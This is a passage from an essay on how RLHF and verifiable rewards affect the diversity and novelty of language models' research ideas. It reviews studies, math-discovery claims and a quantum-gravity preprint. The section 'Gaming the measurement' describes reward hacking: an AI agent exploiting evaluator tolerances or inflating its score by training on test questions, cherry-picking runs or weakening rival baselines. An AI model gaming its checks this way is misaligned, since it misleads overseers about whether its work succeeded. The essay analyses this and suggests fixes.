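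Tools can give the policy new information before it proposes an idea. Suppose the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking up a particular obscure paper and, after reading it, a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing the idea. The overall probability is then one in a million, a thousand times higher than before. A surprising experimental result can help even more, since the policy can measure what it would otherwise have to guess. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose doubts about reinforcement learning are discussed below, suggest repeated interaction with an environment as one way to get past the base model's limits.

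### Why ratings narrow the output

Rare ideas become even harder to find if training makes a model's output less varied. The formula for the best policy greatly magnifies small differences in reward, although two answers with equal rewards keep the relative frequency they had in the base model. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.3 points multiplies the relative frequency of the better-liked answer by 20, even though only 57% of raters would prefer it.

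In an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examined each stage of training two base models to summarise text and follow instructions. RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning on example answers did, especially when the inputs were very unlike the training data. But it significantly reduced the diversity of the outputs on several measures.

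Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put much of the blame on the raters. They argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, a finding from cognitive psychology that they also report in preference datasets, and they call this typicality bias. A simple way to model it is to add $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ to the reward, so that an answer gains points just for being likely. The best policy then becomes

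$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{merit}}(y)/\beta}$$

If α equals β, training squares the base model's probabilities. Two equally good ideas that the base model proposes in a ratio of 10 to 1 will appear in a ratio of 100 to 1 after training. With both constants at 0.1, the one-in-a-billion idea falls a further 2.1 points behind an answer that the base model almost always gives. To make up 10% of answers after training, the idea would have to be good enough to win 98% of comparisons on merit alone, up from 86%.

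*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that raters favour likely answers even among answers matched for correctness. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will therefore reproduce this bias, so more data wouldn't remove it.

The evidence is mixed on which stage of training reduces diversity. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and that training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, drew answers that all meant the same thing, though that may be appropriate for factual questions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work in which some families of models lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and reports that some models are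 more varied than the human data they should match. The example answers used in fine-tuning can also be repetitive. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and people named Elias to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data.

The loss of variety can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked instruction-tuned models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of the calls returned the same option. In some cases the favoured option led by more than 14 nats, which is odds of over a million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

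### Similar answers from different models

A developer might try to recover some variety by sampling from several models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 25 models and 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

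For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. When they compared same-request answers with different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody collected answers from people, so we don't know how much of the rest is specific to AI.

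Both groups agree that the metaphors were repetitive. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, in which time is a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90.2% of the responses that Jiang's team shared with them, and weaving in only 3.3%. In their own test of 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% of responses, and many rarer images also appeared. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

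These studies don't show that ratings caused the similarity, because neither compared models before and after training on preferences. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible explanations. Using 25 human judgements of each example, they also found that reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. This matters for RLHF because a research idea that divides experts is likely to be that sort of answer.

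### Getting some of the variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. They report that this method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as directly asking for a single response.

Much of Verbalized Sampling's benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request to list all the answers, if not worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity, contrary to the original Hivemind paper's view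 that fixing the problem would require training.

Other remedies change the training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reviews attempts to replace the KL penalty with other measures of drift, which made outputs more diverse but less aligned with people's preferences. Another approach adds measures of variety to the reward. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that developers can steer it towards different kinds of answer, and reports that this kept outputs diverse during later reinforcement learning on maths and code.

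An unusual answer isn't necessarily a good one, so these methods still need somebody or something to pick out the valuable ideas. They also help most with ideas that are uncommon rather than extremely rare. Even a request for five hundred ideas is very unlikely to turn up one that the model would write once in a billion tries.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Problems with verifiable answers make it easier to test whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what its base model can do, because a program can check thousands of attempts. Researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is $1-(1-s)^k$.

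A base model might solve each of two problems 1% of the time and, after training, solve the first 60% of the time and the second once in 100,000 tries. Its pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, would rise from 1% to 30%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve the first and have only a 1% chance of solving the second.

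Yue and colleagues observed this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base and trained versions of several models on maths, programming and problems that include images. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base versions overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions.

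A model can reach a correct answer by luck if it guesses often enough, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. In one set, the base model had solved 25 hard problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve. This fits the sampling explanation, because the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one would rarely produce.

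The best-known opposing claim comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 paper in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that long training can substantially extend a model's reasoning in areas where its base model is weak. Their method periodically resets the reference model for the KL penalty. In the ideal case, k rounds of training with the same reward lead to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, the same result as one round with a penalty k times weaker.

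Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared ProRL's released models with the base model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. In results revised in 2026, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model had missed but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%.

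ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains make it look worse than it was, because its base model had solved three times as many questions as it had missed. ProRL failed 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and solved 5.7% of those the base model had missed. Chance also produces some losses and gains when success is rare. It can't plausibly explain ProRL's results, but it could easily explain the 23 losses and 16 gains of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, another model in the study. On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead of its base model for as long as Wu and colleagues kept sampling.

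The training method also matters. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same maths problems in two ways and allowed 256 attempts at each test question. After supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, the model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, it solved fewer than the base model on four of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic about reinforcement learning. A curriculum moves from easier problems to harder ones, which can supply the intermediate steps that a rare solution needs.

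Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably less than 1 in 2,700, but it could be 1 in 10,000, one in a billion or practically zero. If the model often solves the problem after training, one researcher can call that a new ability and another can say the base model already had it. The distinction hardly matters to a user who can't run 10,000 attempts.

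Evaluating large numbers of research ideas takes a long time. At the Stanford study's rate of about half an hour per review, one expert would need around two years of full-time work to read 8,192 proposals, and trying them all would take centuries. A training method that makes good ideas appear more often is therefore valuable, even if it adds no new ones. The danger is that it does this by removing a few ideas whose value nobody has recognised yet, a loss that won't show up on any benchmark the way a missed maths problem would.

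### The kinds of idea models prefer

The narrowing also appears in research proposals. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) extracted the main ideas of 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it and asked for a new idea. Another model sorted every human and AI idea by motivation and method, with seven categories for each.

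| | Human ideas | AI ideas, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is mainly to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Human researchers' motivations were about as varied as if they had used six of the seven kinds equally often. For the AI models, the equivalent number was between 2.9 and 4.4. Human papers more often explained something, measured it or exposed a way it could fail.

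The prompt may have caused some of this, because it told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given. A person asked to find a gap across six papers might also propose combining two of them. The human ideas came from thousands of research teams, too, while each set of AI ideas came from a single model. Chen and colleagues don't test whether preference training made the models this way.

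Training on ratings can reach a neglected kind of idea much more easily than a single idea with a probability of one in a billion. If a policy proposes a new measuring instrument 1% of the time, a group of 64 samples has about an even chance of containing one. With β at 0.1, raising the share to 12% would take a reward advantage of only 0.26 points. Ratings could probably change the mix of ideas if raters wanted a different one, but finding a particular instrument that changes a field would still be hard.

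### Ninety thousand proposals and the papers of 2026

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI research proposals with what researchers went on to do. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The areas ranged in size from automated research, with 1,136 papers in 2026, to machine learning systems, with 5,188. Some of the AI agents received only a description of the area, while others got a topic, an overview of popular directions or earlier agents' proposals.

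A language model summarized each proposal and each 2026 paper as a contribution type, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. For every paper, a judge compared it with the five nearest proposals on these points. Rarer matches counted more. In machine learning systems, for example, 43% of papers shared their motivation with another paper but only 4% shared their approach, so a matching approach counted almost four times as much as a matching motivation.

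Human papers matched one another on 10.5–13.9% of the available credit, depending on the area. The AI proposals reached 18% of that human level on average, and came somewhat closer in the literature they cited, at 26%. The models were also better at choosing the same problems as researchers than at finding the same solutions. For example, a 2026 paper describes reducing the overhead of loading parts of a large language model from memory by retraining the component that selects the parts so that it reuses recent ones. One AI proposal addressed the same problem by predicting which parts would be needed next, without changing the model. Another proposed the paper's approach.

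Comparing an AI agent with the human level favors the humans, because the agent can read nothing after 2025, while researchers in 2026 could read each other's preprints and respond to the same new systems. But four of the six AI models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers. Those four matched fewer ideas than the two older models, at 14% of the human level compared with 26%.

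Zhong and colleagues then asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. Half of the documents had a match on the other side. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores were:

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 49.5 | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals that matched none | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

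Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. These proposals did score lowest, but their overall rating was barely below that of the matched ones, and both groups trailed their human counterparts by 11 points. The larger gap was in expected success, which reviewers had to guess. Published papers also have an advantage on this measure, because researchers tend to abandon projects that fail. The review wasn't fully blind in practice either, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, along with 39% of the human papers.

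Matching the community's ideas is also different from making a discovery. A proposal that perfectly matches a 2026 paper describes work researchers were about to do anyway, so it would mainly save them time. The matching score could not distinguish an idea the whole field overlooked from a worthless one, because neither would match anything. The score is a poor measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, at 22.5 overall. A developer who used the score as a reward would train the policy to predict next year's consensus.

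More sampling did little to close the gap. Zhong and colleagues expanded two models' sets of proposals from 300 to the number of human papers in each area, an increase of up to 17 times. The matching scores rose slowly, then levelled off well below the human level. Five thousand samples are too few to show what a model might propose once in a million tries, but already far more than a research group could read.

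## What training and search on checkable results have discovered

A computer can check far more proofs than a research group can read proposals. Where such a check exists, it avoids two of the problems with ratings, because it isn't biased against unfamiliar ideas and can pick out one success among thousands of failures with little effort. Some developers use the check for training, so each result changes the model. Others use it only to select which outputs to keep, which leaves the model unchanged. Selection can also lead to a discovery, but it isn't evidence that rewards taught the model anything.

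### Learning from a proof checker

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, which it introduced in 2024, on the results of such checks. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained AlphaProof on them by reinforcement learning, much as it had trained AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero on board games. The model attempts a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. Even a mistranslated statement is useful, because the model can still try to prove or refute it.

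In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of training on long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025).

AlphaProof also trains while it works on a hard problem. It generates millions of similar problems, tries to solve them and learns from the successes. For example, if it can't prove a statement for all whole numbers, it might first prove it for even numbers, and learning from that could make the full proof more likely. This training helps it find solutions that it would almost never produce at the first attempt.

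At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, AlphaProof and a geometry program called AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal (Marcus, 2025, *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*). They solved four problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the organisers already had solutions. So a model can learn very difficult reasoning by training with a proof checker, but these proofs contained nothing new to mathematicians.

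### Search with a model that doesn't learn

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for a program that scores well on a test. It uses the check only to select programs, and never changes the language model that writes them. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. The best of these go into the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system also considers features such as a program's length and complexity, to keep the population diverse.

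One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying a method from 1969 twice takes 49. Anyone can check the new formula by expanding it, so the result doesn't depend on people finding it plausible.

Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in fields such as geometry and number theory. Dong-A Ilbo reports that it matched the best known answer on most and improved on it in some. When the article appeared, Tao was preparing two papers based on AlphaEvolve's findings. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems such as planning a short route through many cities.

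People do a lot of the work here. The user writes the problem statement and a starting program, and usually supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Much of their skill went into working out what to measure, which is close to what Silver and Sutton want users to do at the upper level of their scheme.

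The choice of language model may matter less than the search and the evaluator. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also reports that openly available models gave a good balance of quality and cost.

### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) combines training and search. Its system, TTT-Discover, attempts one problem repeatedly and updates the model based on each attempt's score. Training on a test problem is normally cheating because it can leak the answer, but here nobody knows the answer. The goal is one exceptional solution, so it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else.

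Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor fit for this goal because it maximises the average reward. An objective that fits better is

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{\lambda R(y)}\big]$$

where R is the reward and λ is a positive number. When λ is close to zero, J is just the average reward. As λ grows, J approaches the highest reward that the policy can get. Suppose one policy always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.5 on 99% of its attempts and 1.0 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.600 against 0.505. With λ at 20, the second wins by 0.77 to 0.60, so training would favour the policy that occasionally does something excellent.

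TTT-Discover used an openly available model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem. It slightly improved the best known bound, previously held by AlphaEvolve, on a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers. It also wrote faster code for graphics processors. People had chosen both problems, and a program could check both results.

The method needs a score that can improve gradually. When the task is to find a short route, for example, the model can learn from each small reduction in length. A proof either passes or fails, so if every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* names pass-or-fail problems, along with problems that no program can check, as the most important direction for future work.

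A successor, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains even less of the system. A small model learns to suggest high-level changes, and a much larger model, which isn't trained, writes the solutions. In one task, the solution is a program that packs irregular shapes into a space, and the reward is how well it packs them. The small model learns from the results which directions are worth trying, a narrow kind of research taste. But it learns this for one problem at a time, and only after trying many directions that fail.

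### Correct answers to the wrong question

Erdős left more than 1,000 problems when he died in 1996, and AI developers have used them as a test of discovery. The first big claim was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's search was useful, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

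A month later, Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved problem 124 in six hours. A proof checker confirmed the proof of the statement it was given. But Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben* (2025) reports that the problem exists in two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, not the one mathematicians had intended. Tao explained that Erdős had left out an important assumption in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem, which made the easier version follow from a known result.

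In January 2026, Erdős Problem 728 became the first that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone with no earlier solution in the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that the website's wording of the problem was vague, so it wasn't clear what Erdős had intended. A volunteer who had found old solutions to other problems thought to be newly solved searched for one to this problem and found none.

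Such successes were rare in DeepMind's broader sweep. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 (6.5%) of the 200 candidate solutions DeepMind graded were "meaningfully correct". DeepMind said its agent Aletheia had solved four problems autonomously, including number 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. *LeanMarathon*'s system later formalised the paper containing that solution in 8,513 lines of Lean, so in this case the formal check came after the discovery.

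*LeanMarathon* presents formal proof as the way to close the gap between candidate solutions and meaningful ones. Formal proof can catch faulty arguments, but Aristotle's first proof of problem 124 would also have passed, so someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one people care about.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing results on much better-known problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens cost roughly $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success.

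On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another, unreleased model. They form 372 families, and each may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took on average the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't publish the failures, but if each family roughly corresponds to one problem, about one problem in eleven led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing.

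The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The manuscript narrows down where those zeros can be far more than earlier work did.

About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs and correct claims.

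Independent checking has been slower. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and one of those had a formal proof. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish the work, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group didn't vouch for the results.

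Many of the papers are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), another said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Reviewers like these might well have given a correct proof a low rating. That supports Silver and Sutton's argument, but the complaint is also fair, because mathematicians can't build on a proof they don't understand.

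### What a formal proof certifies

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof but had so far learned very little from it.

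OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Readers therefore can't rely on the Lean proof to show that each of the paper's steps is right.

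A certificate can also cover less than the claim. In November, OpenAI said it had determined exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that the Lean proof covers only methods that don't use division, while the manuscript claims a more general result.

The most thorough check so far was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof within a day, using several independent checkers. They checked an exported copy so that malicious code in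 the original files couldn't interfere. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they also confirmed the proof used no extra assumptions.

On the same day, mathematicians learned of a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. He had shared it with colleagues months earlier, and they were still working through it when Understanding AI published *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They had already spent longer on it than a computer took to check 17 million lines.

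But no human fully understands the 17 million lines yet. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis was true, and Tao had said they prize it partly because a proof would probably need new mathematics or a connection between separate fields. The checkers can't show whether Alpöge and Claude found something like that, because it is a question about the proof's worth.

Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work for about six weeks. He says he pointed Claude towards promising approaches, and that Claude went well beyond him in the final stages. The proof was a collaboration, but he didn't have to understand every argument for the checkers to accept it.

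### How little developers disclose

These results would be much better evidence about training if the companies explained how they trained their models. In 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad with models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning, but Marcus complained that neither company gave much detail. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's statement that the 2026 model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, but that does not show what the rewards were.

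The rewards could have come from Lean, known answers, AI judges or people. NVIDIA's published recipes combine several of these, and other developers may do the same. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that language models can make discoveries, but they give only weak evidence about which kind of reward led to this ability.

OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland argues that people should treat the claim that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model. Earlier, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Others can use GPT-5.5 Pro, a different model that, Mediafax reports, later reproduced the result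 by itself in eight attempts. Unless the published proof was in its training data, GPT-5.5 Pro's chance of finding this solution on each attempt was far higher than one in a billion.

Some mathematicians suspect that the model behind the October manuscripts also chose some of its own problems, because certain questions seemed too specialised, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anybody at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If they are right, the model did part of the work that requires research taste, and nobody outside the company knows how it learned to do it.

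### When the check is an experiment

Outside mathematics, checking an idea usually means trying it. The Stanford researchers who had compared ideas before and after execution later automated experiments on language model training in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*.

They used the results in two ways. In the first, they kept the model that proposed the ideas fixed and gave it the results of earlier ideas. Within ten rounds, this search found a method that raised a model's accuracy on a set of maths problems to 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method. On a second task, it cut the time needed to train a small language model to a target level of performance from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

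The second was reinforcement learning, which raised the average reward but not the highest. So in this study, the check helped more when it only guided a search than when it trained the model.

Training can make a model more reliable and raise the average quality of its ideas while making its best idea worse. If the quality of its ideas follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 1,000 ideas will be about 3.2 points above the average. If training then raises the average by 1 point but halves the spread, the best of 1,000 will be only about 2.6 points above the old average. An objective that gives extra weight to exceptional results might avoid this, but the Stanford group's experiment rewarded the average.

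People chose both tasks, and each had a single number to improve. The experiments could show that a method worked on its task, but not that the method was new to the field or would help with larger models.

### Gaming the measurement

A model can learn to exploit errors in how an outcome is measured. For example, an evaluator for packing circles into a square might ignore overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit to allow for rounding errors. A long enough search will find arrangements in which the circles overlap by slightly less than that. If the best known packing is already very tight, these overlaps may be enough to appear to beat the record.

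AlphaEvolve's users had a related problem and spent months finding constraints that they hadn't written down. They did this by looking at the solutions and recognising the invalid ones, which is much harder with a complicated experiment. An AI agent that writes the code for testing its own idea could raise its reward by training on the test questions, choosing the most favourable of twenty runs or comparing its method with a badly tuned rival.

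This is overoptimisation again, with a flawed test in place of a flawed reward model. Developers can often repair the test by hiding its questions, repeating the experiment on new data or measuring the results with an independent program, much as the Lean community used several checkers on the Riemann proof. A prejudice that all the raters share is harder to find and fix. But hidden tests help only if somebody has thought of the right thing to test.

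### A theory of gravity with nothing to check it

On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who is also affiliated with Stanford, posted a preprint on quantum gravity. Physicists have tried for about a century to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Chandrasekaran worked on his proposal with GPT-6 Astra for several months and used about 400 million tokens. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he thinks the scientist should choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge the answers, while AI agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments.

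The preprint describes the region between two events using the light that leaves the first and the light that converges on the second. Its calculation for a process involving two gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity) gives a finite answer, where the usual approximation gives infinity. It also recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* reports that a small correction to this formula matches one that the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived by another method.

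These matches are encouraging, but the author could have known the right answers beforehand. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), published five days before the preprint, explains why this matters. Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured, but physicists also wanted it to predict something new. Astronomers confirmed such a prediction during the eclipse of 1919, when they measured how the Sun bends starlight.

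Chandrasekaran's theory makes no prediction that anyone can currently test, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*. It covers only empty space, and one important step is plausible but unproved. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) reports another objection. In Einstein's theory, the laws of physics don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The preprint assumes its quantum version also has this property, without showing that a consistent theory of this kind exists.

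Experts disagreed sharply about the preprint. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim thought it solved none of the serious problems, while the mathematician Peter Woit called it worthless. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was more impressed and pointed out that the work in it would once have taken years. Oppenheim has a rival theory, which may affect his judgement but also means he knows the subject well.

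Woit added that he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and that none had held up. That is a good reason to be sceptical, but it would apply equally to the first correct paper. A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn to give all papers of this kind a low score.

Formal checking can help with part of a physics paper. In October, the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who was visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to extend a method for simulating certain particles on a grid. *AI and Chiral Fermions* reports that he proposed the strategy, he and his colleagues suggested tests, and Astra carried out the tests, including some in Lean. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but experiments are needed to check whether those assumptions hold in nature.

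Chandrasekaran himself says that people have to judge whether a result is legitimate or relevant when formal tools can't. Oppenheim asked another AI model, Claude, to review the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems, which physicists can now check one by one.

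## Whether AI assistance can make human ratings reach further

A physicist can use Claude's list of problems with the quantum gravity preprint without trusting Claude's overall verdict. Raters who can't judge a piece of work alone might judge it better with this kind of help. The AI system searches for problems, which takes time and wide reading, and the person decides whether each one is real.

### Critics that point out flaws

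William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested in 2022 whether AI assistance helps people find flaws in summaries of short texts. They trained a language model to write critiques, such as noting that a summary left out an important point. People looking for flaws found about 50% more when they were shown the critiques, which also helped with summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. The critiques seemed to leave out some of what the models had learned, since the models could sometimes identify a bad answer without producing a critique that explained why it was bad.

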